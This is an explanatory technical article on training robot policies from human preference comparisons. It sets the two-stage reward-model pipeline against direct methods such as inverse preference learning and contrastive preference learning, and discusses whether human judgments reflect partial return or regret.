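# Learning robot policies directly from preferences, without a reward model

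## What does it mean to train a robot from comparisons, with or without a reward model?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot, or any other machine that acts step by step, from human judgments about which of two stretches of behavior is better. Most methods use the judgments to learn a numerical score for behavior, then train the robot to score highly. A smaller group, which has grown quickly since 2023, trains the robot directly on the judgments.

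A robot arm is learning to pick up a can and drop it into a bin. A person watches two clips of the arm, each about two seconds long. In clip A, the gripper drifts to the left for a moment, then closes on the can and lifts it. In clip B, the gripper comes straight down and knocks the can over. The person picks clip A. That choice is the only training signal. The person doesn't score the clips or say that the drift in clip A was a mistake.

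People train robots from comparisons, even though each one carries little information, because the alternatives are often worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula over sensor readings that defines a well-scrambled egg. Demonstrating the task is sometimes possible, but not when the robot has many joints and a body unlike ours. It is usually easy, though, to recognize the better of two attempts.

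### Policies, rewards and values

The state s is what the robot's controller receives at one time step, such as joint angles and object positions, or camera images. The action a is the command it sends back. In *RoMAN-Flow*'s (2026) version of the can task, the controller receives two small camera images and sends back seven numbers. A policy π(a|s), usually a neural network, gives a probability distribution over actions in each state. In this literature, training a robot means adjusting its policy.

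Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using a reward r(s,a), a number for how good it is to take action a in state s. The policy should collect a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

V(s) is a policy's expected return from state s onward. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the first action is a and the policy chooses every action after that. Researchers often call a network that estimates Q a critic. V\* and Q\* are the values of these functions for the best possible policy. The optimal advantage, Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s), measures how much worse it is to take action a than to act optimally.

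A segment σ is a short run of states and actions cut from a recording. A comparison is a label that marks one segment of a pair, σ⁺, as preferred to the other, σ⁻. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Inverse Preference Learning* that a longer segment can carry more information per label, but the label may be noisier. The two segments usually start in different states, which makes them a little harder to compare fairly. Clip A may look better partly because the gripper began closer to the can.

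### Fitting a reward model

The two-stage pipeline rests on an assumption about where comparisons come from. Suppose the person has some reward function in mind, though nobody can write it down, and tends to prefer the segment that collects more of it. (Whether people really judge by total reward, or by regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of optimal behavior, is a dispute of its own.) A network r̂(s,a), the reward model, estimates this function. Add up its outputs over the steps of a segment and call the sum R̂(σ). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, then gives the probability that the person prefers σ⁺:

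P(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻) = exp R̂(σ⁺) / [exp R̂(σ⁺) + exp R̂(σ⁻)]

Only the difference between the two sums matters. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5; if σ⁺ leads by 2, it is 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Training minimizes the average, over all comparisons, of

−log P(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻)

This loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred segment 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points lower, so training corrects the model mainly through the comparisons it gets wrong.

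So far this is ordinary supervised classification. Recovering a reward from the result is harder, because the labels don't fully determine it. When the segments have equal length, adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model's outputs to a mean of zero and a constant spread. The labels also don't determine how the total is divided among the steps, which is harder to resolve. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the loss constrains only the sum. If a five-step segment should total 5, the model can fit the label equally well by giving all 5 to the moment when the gripper closes or 1 to every step, including the leftward drift.

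Human labelers make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers any given comparison at random. They counted a tie as half a vote for each segment and dropped pairs that the person could not compare.

### From reward model to policy

In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize return under r̂. It can do so online or offline.

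In online learning, the robot keeps acting while it learns. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a loop of four repeating phases: collecting behavior with the current policy, asking for comparisons, refitting the reward model, and improving the policy. Repetition matters because a policy that improves against a fixed r̂ can start behaving in ways that no one has compared, where r̂ may be badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting these errors.

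In offline learning, the data are fixed in advance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) explains that this is practical because letting an untrained policy explore with a real robot is costly or dangerous, while old recordings are often available. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual offline setup, in which a small set of segments comes with comparisons and a much larger set has no labels. The reward model learns from the small set and then assigns a reward to every step in the large one. The labeled sets in that paper held between 100 and 500 comparisons.

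The simplest way to use recordings is behavior cloning, which trains the policy to give high probability to the recorded actions by maximizing the average of log π(a|s). It needs no reward, and it copies clip B as faithfully as clip A. Offline reinforcement learning is meant to outperform the behavior policy, the one that produced the data. To do this, an algorithm normally has to estimate Q for actions that no one tried. Some of those estimates come out too high by accident, and a policy that maximizes Q selects the overestimated actions.

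Kostrikov and colleagues' Implicit Q-Learning avoids the problem by never evaluating an action outside the data. Combining it with a reward model gives P-IQL, the baseline that researchers most often compare with direct methods.

1. Fit r̂ to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and use it to label every recorded step.
2. Fit V(s) to the values Q(s,a) of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error. At a setting of τ = 0.9, an error where Q exceeds V counts nine times as much as an equal error the other way. V therefore settles near the value of the better recorded actions in that state.
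3. Fit Q(s,a) to the target r̂(s,a) + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. Steps 2 and 3 alternate.
4. Train the policy by behavior cloning in which each recorded action has the weight exp(β[Q(s,a) − V(s)]). At β = 0 this is plain cloning; as β grows, the policy copies little besides the best actions.

Kostrikov and colleagues train two Q-networks and use the lower of the two estimates to guard against overestimation. That makes five networks: the reward model, two Q-networks, V and the policy. Hejna and Sadigh say "up to four" for preference-based methods in general, because not every algorithm has a separate V, but their parameter counts are consistent with five. The version with a reward model has 348,426 parameters and the version without has 278,537, about one fifth fewer. Removing the reward model also reduces tuning, which may matter more. A reward model needs its own architecture,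 learning rate and stopping point, and Hejna and Sadigh found that performance suffered when they trained it for too few steps or too many. Finding the right number takes a validation set, which uses scarce comparisons that could otherwise go to training.

An error in the first network, r̂, spreads to all the others. Suppose r̂ wrongly rewards the leftward drift, so that its reward is 0.1 too high at each step in some cluster of states. The target for Q includes this error directly, and also includes the errors of later steps through V(s′). If the robot stays in those states, at γ = 0.99, the excess can build up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The asymmetric loss for V favors high values of Q, whether or not they are correct. Policy training then exponentiates the advantage, so at β = 3, an advantage that is too high by 1 makes an action's weight about twenty times too large. The later steps don't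 use the comparisons, so they can't detect the error.

An and colleagues plotted predicted against true reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found a poor match. One plot is weak evidence, and a reward model can be numerically far off and still rank actions well enough to yield a good policy. Taranovic and colleagues found that the same learned scoring function predicted much better on whole segments, the kind of input it had trained on, than on single steps. So part of the problem comes from learning a reward from segments in one stage and using it to score single steps in the next, which a bigger or better-trained reward network would not necessarily fix.

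### Three benchmarks

Nearly all the experiments on these methods use simulated robots, and three benchmarks recur. *Meta-World* (2019) scores a robot arm by its success rate on 50 manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Fu's *D4RL* (2020) tests offline reinforcement learning on fixed datasets, which include hopping and walking robots, a many-jointed hand and a kitchen. Robomimic, from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), tests how well a policy can learn from human demonstrations of uneven quality, on tasks such as moving a can.

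The age of all three benchmarks is a drawback. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) showed that MetaWorld's built-in rewards changed at some point without documentation, so published results from different years may not be comparable. *D5RL* (2024) warns that scores on the most popular offline datasets are approaching their ceiling.

### How the reward model became standard

Learning from comparisons began in robotics with small systems. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train swarm robots for which no good simulator existed. Their robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and an algorithm fitted a score to the rankings and used that score to search for the next policy to demonstrate. The score was a weighted sum of the time the robot spent in each kind of sensor-and-motor state, so it graded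 whole policies rather than single actions. They aimed to learn from a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings, and tested the method on one robot in a maze and on two robots that had to move in step. Their follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), chose the demonstrations more carefully so that the expert had to give fewer rankings.

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced whole demonstrations with pairs of short snippets that began in the same state. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever snippet is closer to what that policy would have done. From the expert's answers they inferred a probability distribution over the target policy's parameters, without reinforcement learning. In today's terms this was a direct method, ten years early, but a modest one, since the policies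 were simple functions of hand-built features and the "expert" was a program. Christiano and colleagues describe the same model as one in which the reward is the distance to an unknown target policy, so whether the method has a reward depends on how it is described.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train deep networks, which they estimated needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. No person can judge that much behavior, but a reward model can, and in their experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. On simulated robotics tasks they used 700 human comparisons per task. Each experiment with human labelers took between half an hour and five hours of a person's time, and about an hour was enough to teach new behaviors such as a backflip. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort,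 mainly because short clips are quick to judge. The method became the default for robots and later for language models.

The reward model reduced the human labeling needed for online learning by scoring the policy's new behavior. Offline, the policy produces no new behavior to score, so there is much less reason to use a reward model, though it can still extend a few hundred labels to a large unlabeled dataset.

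### What direct methods remove

*RoDiF* (2026) sorts preference-based methods into reward-based and reward-free ones. The second label covers some very different amounts of demolition.

Hejna and Sadigh's inverse preference learning removes only the reward network. It trains the Q-function on the comparisons and computes an implicit reward from the Q-function rather than from a separate network. It still uses critics, a value network and reinforcement learning.

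Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove the value functions as well and train nothing but the policy. Their method depends on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random as well as for collecting return. At each step the policy receives

r(s,a) − α log π(a|s)

The second term is large when the chosen action was unlikely, so it rewards the policy for spreading its choices. The temperature α sets the strength of this incentive. Under this objective, the best policy picks actions in proportion to exp(Q\*(s,a)/α). If one action's Q\* is 1 higher than another's, the policy is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it at α = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at α = 0.1. The policy's probabilities therefore encode an estimate of how good each action is, so they can be fitted to comparisons without a separate value network.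 A common variant replaces the reward for randomness with a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy, usually the pretrained one.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) also trains neither a reward model nor a critic, but it works online. It collects several judgments on each pair of segments, converts the share of votes into an estimated difference in return, and uses this estimate to push the policy toward the preferred segment's actions. Both methods still assume that the person's choices reflect a hidden reward function.

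An and colleagues drop that assumption too. Their method, DPPO, measures how far the actions a policy would take are from those in a segment, and trains the policy to be closer to preferred segments than to rejected ones. Wilson and colleagues had imagined their expert comparing segments in much the same way.

| Method | Networks it trains | What ranks the segments |
|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | Reward, two critics, value, policy | Sum of modeled rewards |
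| Inverse preference learning (with Implicit Q-Learning) | Two critics, value, policy | Sum of implicit rewards |
| Contrastive preference learning | Policy | Sum of the policy's log-probabilities |
| DPPO | Preference predictor, policy | Distance from the policy's actions |

DPPO's extra network predicts which of two whole segments a person would prefer, and An and colleagues use it to label their unlabeled data. So a method can do without rewards and still train in two stages. PAWS is harder to classify. Taranovic and colleagues fit a separate network to the comparisons, as the standard pipeline does, but it estimates advantages rather than rewards. They apply it only to whole segments, to decide how strongly the policy should copy each one, and they train no critic. PAWS counts as direct by the usual definition because it has no reward model, but a mistake in the advantage network would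 still affect what the policy learns.

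## Does a human comparison report total reward or regret?

The same comparisons can train a reward model or, as in PAWS, a network that estimates advantages. Either network only has to predict which segment the person picked, so the meaning of its output depends on how the person was choosing.

The two-stage pipeline normally assumes that people compare partial returns. The partial return R(σ) is the sum of the person's own rewards within a segment. In logistic form, the Bradley-Terry model is then

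P(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻) = logistic[R(σ⁺) − R(σ⁻)], where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare how far each segment falls short of optimal behavior. The regret of one step is its optimal advantage, A\*(s,a), with the sign reversed. A segment's regret is the sum over its steps, and people prefer the segment with less of it:

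regret(σ) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)] = −Σ A\*(s,a)

P(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻) = logistic[regret(σ⁻) − regret(σ⁺)]

If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the values of the intermediate states cancel:

regret(σ) = V\*(first state) − [R(σ) + V\*(last state)]

Regret therefore includes partial return, but it also takes account of how good the situation was at the start and at the end.

Suppose a robot is 10 steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 per step, so V\* is −10. In one clip it takes three steps toward the goal. Its partial return is −3 and V\* is now −7, so its regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. In another clip it takes three steps away from the goal. Its partial return is again −3, but V\* is now −13, so its regret is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. Each step away adds 2 to the regret, 1 for the step itself and 1 for the step back. Because the partial returns are equal, the partial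 return model predicts that people will choose each clip with probability 0.5, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the first with probability 0.998.

The models can also favor opposite segments. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds toward a brick wall and another scrapes the wall while swerving to avoid a crash. The first car has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit the wall yet, but the second has the lower regret.

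The total-reward and regret models agree when actions have predictable results and both segments have the same start state and the same end state, because the extra terms cancel. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates comparisons of whole trajectories partly for this reason, and notes that this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve the credit. Short robot clips rarely meet these conditions.

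### How people compared short drives

Knox and colleagues used a delivery game to test whether partial return or regret better explains people's preferences. A van moves around a 10 × 10 grid, earning $50 for reaching its destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep. Either event ends the episode. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick, and some squares hold a coin that adds $1 or a roadblock that subtracts $1. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk learned the rules, drove the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment. This isn't possible when the rewards are unknown, as when a person judges a robot's grasp by their own standards.

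The researchers kept 50 of 143 participants, after dropping 58 for poor answers to a quiz about the rules and 35 for preferring, at least once, to hit a sheep. That left 1,812 comparisons. On held-out data, the partial return model had an average loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for always guessing 0.5. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 54% and 56% for people's actual answers. Both figures are modest, but the test was hard because the researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree, and an answer of "same" gives a loss of at least 0.69 whatever a model predicts. Allowing for some random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved neither model.

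The researchers also fitted a more flexible model that could weigh the start value, partial return and end value separately. Regret would give them weights of −1, 1 and 1. The fitted weights, rescaled, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, and the loss fell to 0.55. So people gave the van's end state almost as much weight as the reward it had collected, but adjusted for its start state only about half as much as regret would. These weights are still much closer to regret than to partial return, which ignores both states. However, people who judge robot clips in the same way would tend to favor clips that start in a better state.

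### What the comparisons can teach

Knox and colleagues then learned a reward function under each model and computed the best policy for it. They scored policies on a scale where random driving gets 0 and optimal driving gets 1. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models led to nearly optimal policies. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to nearly optimal policies more often.

The gap was far wider on the first batch of data, which held 1,437 comparisons. The regret model's policy scored 0.999 and the partial return model's scored −12.7. The researchers collected the second batch solely to help the partial return model.

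This failure comes from the constant that comparisons between segments of equal length leave undetermined, so we can learn little about human psychology from it. The constant can change what the van should do. If each move earns $1 instead of costing $1, the best plan may be to drive around forever. The second batch included segments that ended early. Steps after the end always have reward zero, so the constant no longer cancels. When the researchers removed only those pairs, the score returned to −12.7. They suspect that this flaw partly explains why so many experiments run every episode for a fixed number of steps, which hides the flaw.

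More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the partial return model is not identifiable here. A preference model is identifiable if unlimited comparisons generated by that model always determine which policies are optimal. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise. The top-ranked segments therefore contain every optimal action and no others, which is enough to determine the optimal policies.

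Partial return can fail even when episodes have a fixed length. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, but if the 11 is lowered to 9, the safe action is better. Someone who always prefers the higher partial return ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss in both cases, so we can't tell from their labels which action is better. Someone who judges by regret ranks both risky segments above the safe one in the first case and below it in the second. If people make random errors, the partial return model can still infer the size of the winning reward from how often they prefer a win to the safe action, but only if their errors follow the assumed formula.

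These proofs assume that raters follow a model exactly. They show which model would be more useful if people followed it, but not whether people do.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, explain why a pipeline built on partial return works so well even if people judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both sum a function g(s,a) over each segment and pass the difference between the sums through a logistic function, so their training loss is identical. The learned g approximates the reward if the labels come from partial return, but if they come from regret it approximates the optimal advantage, even if the programmer calls it a reward.

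In the 10-step example, the true reward is −1 for a step in either direction. The optimal advantage is 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away. A robot that uses these advantages as rewards still walks to the goal. In general, optimal advantages used as rewards lead to optimal behavior, because the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage. So the highest possible return is 0, and only optimal behavior achieves it.

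The advantage is even easier to learn from than the true reward, because a bad action brings its full penalty immediately. In 100 simulated tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward, even when the advantage was an estimate. But reinforcement learning is unnecessary once the advantage is known, because choosing the action with the highest advantage in each state is already optimal. Contrastive preference learning builds on this fact.

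Using the learned advantages as rewards can fail when they don't peak at 0. The labels leave a constant undetermined here too, so suppose every estimate is 1.5 too high. A step toward the goal now gives a reward of 1.5, and a step away gives −0.5. The robot gains 1 each time it steps away and back, and if reaching the goal ends the episode, it can keep collecting reward by never getting there. If it instead picked the action with the highest estimate, it would still walk to the goal, because adding a constant doesn't change the ranking.

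Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on small grids. The two ways of using the estimates led to different performance in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction predicted from the best available loop. A policy avoids finishing if it can gain reward by looping, but if every loop loses reward, it tries to end the episode even in tasks where it should keep going. Adding steps after the end of the episode, with reward fixed at zero, moved the peaks closer to 0 but did not remove the bias.

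The reverse mistake, reading comparisons of partial return as advantages, can be worse. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a world with a good state and a bad one. Staying in the good state gives a slightly negative reward, moving to the bad state gives zero, and every step in the bad state gives −1. Someone who compares one-step segments by partial return will prefer moving to staying. A reward model can learn these rewards correctly, and reinforcement learning will then produce a policy that stays in the good state. A method that reads the labels as advantages will instead favor moving, and it has no later stage that could correct the error.

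The 2022 experiments by Knox and colleagues also included simulated raters who followed a different preference model from the one the learning algorithm assumed. Assuming partial return when the labels were based on regret worked better than assuming regret when they were based on partial return. So a direct method based on advantages depends more on its assumption about how people judge than the pipeline it replaces does.

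### What the rater has to know

To judge by regret, a person has to recognize optimal behavior. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less plausible for people with less expertise. They designed their delivery game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route usually wasn't, and regret still predicted people's answers better than total reward did.

The person comparing clips may be wrong about how the world works, as well as unsure of the best action. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it heads left. But there is a wall on the left, and a method that treats the implied advantages as correct will send the robot into it, because that policy is optimal in the world the person imagined.

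Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is the bootstrapped return, R(σ) + V(last state), where V is the future reward the person expects, rightly or wrongly. The algorithm learns r and V as separate functions. They prove that if the person judges each segment by the future they imagine will follow it, r then captures the person's goals even if V contains mistaken beliefs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice.

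Separating goals from beliefs takes a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters with the same goal but different beliefs on a grid of 25 squares, and recovered the shared reward from either one. They needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reach an error of 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1. An and colleagues' robot datasets contained at most 500 comparisons. Marklund and Van Roy's study used no human data. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues had tried a similar score, partial return plus the optimal value of the last state. The regret model led to policies at least as good as those from this score at every training size.

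Assmus and colleagues object that people may not know the optimal policy at all. In SP3O they assume that a person adds up the rewards in the clip and then estimates how well the policy on screen would carry on. If a clumsy robot has brought its gripper right up to the can, an expert could finish the job, but this robot may well knock the can over. Regret as Knox and colleagues define it gives full credit for the promising position, while the SP3O model gives less. (Whether regret itself should take the behavior policy into account is a related dispute.)

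The algorithm must also discount future reward the same way the person does. In the 10-step example, walking away from the goal has a regret of 6 without discounting, 5.3 at γ = 0.99, and only 1.6 at γ = 0.9. The predicted preference falls from 0.998 without discounting to 0.84 at γ = 0.9. The partial return of a short clip changes much less, because it doesn't include the rest of the task. No γ is likely to be exactly right, because psychologists and economists have found that people don't usually discount the future by a constant factor per step, as Knox and colleagues point out.

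### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people follow the existing preference models, not to find a better one. They used the delivery game again and compared each group with people they had not tried to influence.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
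|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each segment's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Showing people each path's partial return or regret requires knowing the true reward, so it could not work in practice. Rewording the question takes no extra effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers toward partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect.

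The failure of regret training to carry over to the new game may be the best later evidence for the regret model. Untrained people in that game already followed regret more closely than people trained on partial return followed partial return, so there was less room to improve. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that calculating regret tired people out, and the people trained on regret did report more trouble focusing. The untrained people's behavior supports the 2022 result in a second setting, although the groups were small, the setting was another grid, and several of the researchers were the same.

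Labels that agreed better with a preference model did not always produce better policies. In the delivery game, people who learned to judge by partial return gave labels more consistent with that model, but the reward functions learned from those labels performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to the model's identifiability problem.

None of these results shows whether people judge decisions or outcomes, because in both games the same action always had the same effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Regret then depends on whether entering the tunnel was a good decision, while a second measure, the change in expected return, depends on where the van came out. They wrote one question to favor each measure and put each question to ten people. Neither question shifted answers significantly toward its intended measure, and the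 one meant to draw attention to outcomes, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", shifted them significantly toward regret.

The same ambiguity arises with robots whenever a grip slips by chance. A person may compare a clip of a well-aimed grasp that fails with a clip of a careless grasp that succeeds, and it is still unclear which people tend to choose.

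## How can a value function replace the reward model?

Hejna and Sadigh's inverse preference learning assumes that people compare partial returns, as the two-stage pipeline normally does. But it calculates the rewards from Q and V, which offline reinforcement learning has to train anyway, so it doesn't need a reward network.

### Solving for the reward

For a fixed policy, Q obeys the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the immediate reward and everything that follows:

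Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

Here E is an average over the states that the action might lead to. Reinforcement learning normally starts with r and looks for Q. Anyone who already has Q and V can solve for r instead:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

This calculation is the inverse Bellman operator, and its result is the implicit reward. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) used it to imitate expert demonstrations with a single Q-function that represented both the reward and the policy. Hejna and Sadigh later applied it to comparisons.

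For a fixed policy, Q and the reward carry the same information because each reward function has exactly one Q-function, and vice versa. If r and Q are lists with one entry per state-action pair, and P holds the probabilities of moving from one pair to the next, the equation becomes r = (I − γP)Q. Solving for Q gives Q = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …, which always converges because γ is below 1. However, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if the reward also depends on where the action leads, Q determines only the average reward over the possible outcomes.

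The next step is to put the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the two clips of the robot and the can last two steps each, γ is 0.9, and the networks currently give these values:

| Step | Q(s,a) | V(s′) | Implicit reward, Q − 0.9V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A: drifts left | 4.0 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Clip A: grips the can | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Clip B: comes straight down | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
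| Clip B: knocks the can over | 2.6 | 3.0 | −0.1 |

The implicit rewards add up to 0.9 for clip A and −0.1 for clip B. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers clip A is 0.73. The person did prefer clip A, so training raises the Q-values in clip A and lowers those in clip B. If each Q-value moves by 0.1 while V stays the same, the difference grows to 1.4 and the probability to 0.80.

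The same Q and V give a different prediction if the person judges by regret. Regret depends on the difference between Q and the value of the current state, while the implicit reward is Q minus the discounted value of the next state. If both clips start in the same state, with V = 4.5, the advantages are −0.5 and 0 in clip A and 0 and −2.4 in clip B, so the probability that the person prefers clip A is 0.87. Knocking the can over barely affects clip B's partial return, because most of the reward it loses would come after the clip ends.

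### Why V has to describe the best policy

The formula works with the V of any policy, so Q can fit the labels perfectly and still describe a bad policy. Suppose lifting the can gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, but V describes a policy that always knocks the can over. Moving the gripper above the can then has a Q of 0, and so does moving it away. Both implicit rewards are correct, but the Q values don't favor approaching the can. If V describes the best policy, being above the can is worth 1. Moving there has a Q of 0.9, and moving one step away has a Q of only 0.73, because the robot has to come back.

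Hejna and Sadigh therefore use an estimate of V\*, the value of the optimal policy, and improve this estimate during training. Some reinforcement learning algorithms estimate V\* directly from Q. Others gradually improve a policy and use its average Q as V. Inverse preference learning can use either kind.

### Fixing the constant

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length. In the two-stage pipeline, researchers can rescale the reward model before reinforcement learning starts. Without a separate reward model, they can't do this, and the constant accumulates in Q over all future steps. If the implicit rewards drift upward during training, the preference labels don't correct the drift, and Q may never converge.

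The scale can drift as well. Once Q ranks every labeled pair correctly, doubling all the implicit rewards lowers the preference loss further.

Comparisons between segments of different lengths could determine the constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons among segments of every length determine the whole reward function if people's errors follow the logistic formula exactly. Some of those comparisons would be strange, such as comparing one step of behavior with none.

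Hejna and Sadigh instead add a penalty to the loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × average of [Q(s,a) − γV(s′)]²

In the example, the average squared reward is about 0.56. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the preference probability at 0.73 but raises this average to 1.96. Of all the constants that could be added, the penalty is smallest for the one that makes the four rewards average zero. The penalty also keeps the scale of the rewards from growing without limit.

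The penalty also affects how credit is divided within a clip. Spreading a total reward of 5 evenly over five steps gives squares that add up to 5, while giving it all to the grasp gives 25, so the penalty favors the even split. Hejna and Sadigh see smoother rewards as a benefit, since a realistic reward shouldn't jump after a tiny change in the action. But an even split also rewards the leftward drift, unless other comparisons show that drifting is worthless.

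Centering the rewards on zero is a convention with no basis in the labels. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this point about *IQ-Learn*, where a similar penalty selects one reward function from many without identifying the true one. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) extends inverse preference learning to teams of agents and uses a penalty that is lowest when the implicit reward is 1 rather than 0.

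The choice can change the best policy when the robot's behavior determines how long an episode lasts, as in the delivery game that Knox and colleagues used. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) describes a related bias in imitation learning methods that implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends.

### The training loop

In the main experiments, Hejna and Sadigh combined their loss with Implicit Q-Learning. On the hopping, walking and Robomimic tasks, they repeated these steps a million times:

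1. Draw 8 comparisons and 256 unlabeled steps.
2. Update Q. The preference loss uses only the comparisons, while the penalty uses both sets of data.
3. Update V on both sets with the lopsided squared error.
4. Update the policy by weighted behavior cloning.

Steps 3 and 4 are the same as in P-IQL. Step 2 replaces both fitting the reward model and fitting Q to its rewards. The policy isn't used to update Q or V, so it could also be trained once at the end.

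The theoretical version of the method updates V using the rule from *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023), which estimates α log E[exp(Q/α)], a soft maximum over the actions in the data. If two equally common actions have Q-values of 4 and 5, the soft maximum is 4.62 at α = 1. The lopsided squared error gives 4.70 at τ = 0.7, the setting in the main experiments. Switching to the soft maximum raised the score on one hopping dataset from 73.6 to 80.4 but lowered it on one walking dataset from 108.5 to 75.2.

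On unlabeled data, the penalty also treats each step as if its reward were zero, because minimizing [Q(s,a) − γV(s′)]² is what ordinary Q-learning would do with zero reward. These steps can still gain value from the states they lead to, through V, and from what the Q-network generalizes from labeled steps. P-IQL instead predicts a reward for each unlabeled step. It isn't clear which works better when labels are scarce. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that with only ten labeled pairs, inverse preference learning did worse than P-IQL on hopping and walking but better on robot-arm tasks.

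Hejna and Sadigh also trained on random windows of the labeled segments, such as 64 steps out of 100, and kept the original label. This assumes that the better segment is usually better in any window. Without the windows, the score on one hopping dataset fell from 74.5 to 51.3, but no other score dropped by more than about six points.

The implicit reward can be miscalculated when actions have unpredictable results, because it depends on the average value of the possible next states and a recording contains only one of them. Suppose a grasp has a Q of 4.5 and is equally likely to lead to a state worth 5 or a state worth 3. Its implicit reward should be 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9. Calculated from a single recording, it is 0 if the grasp succeeds and 1.8 if it slips, so the failed grasp gets the higher reward. The simulated physics in these benchmarks is largely deterministic, so their scores would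 not reveal the problem.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Hejna and Sadigh prove that inverse preference learning converges to the optimal policy for r\*, the reward function that minimizes the preference loss plus the penalty. The theorem's stated conditions are that the reinforcement learning algorithm can find the optimal policy for a given reward, and that the penalty makes the loss strictly convex, so that there is only one r\*. The proof also assumes that Q is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and that each round fits Q completely before V or the policy changes.

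Under these conditions, the implicit reward Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] equals r\* after every round, even though Q and V may describe a poor policy at first and a better one later. The procedure is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning on r\*, although no network represents r\*.

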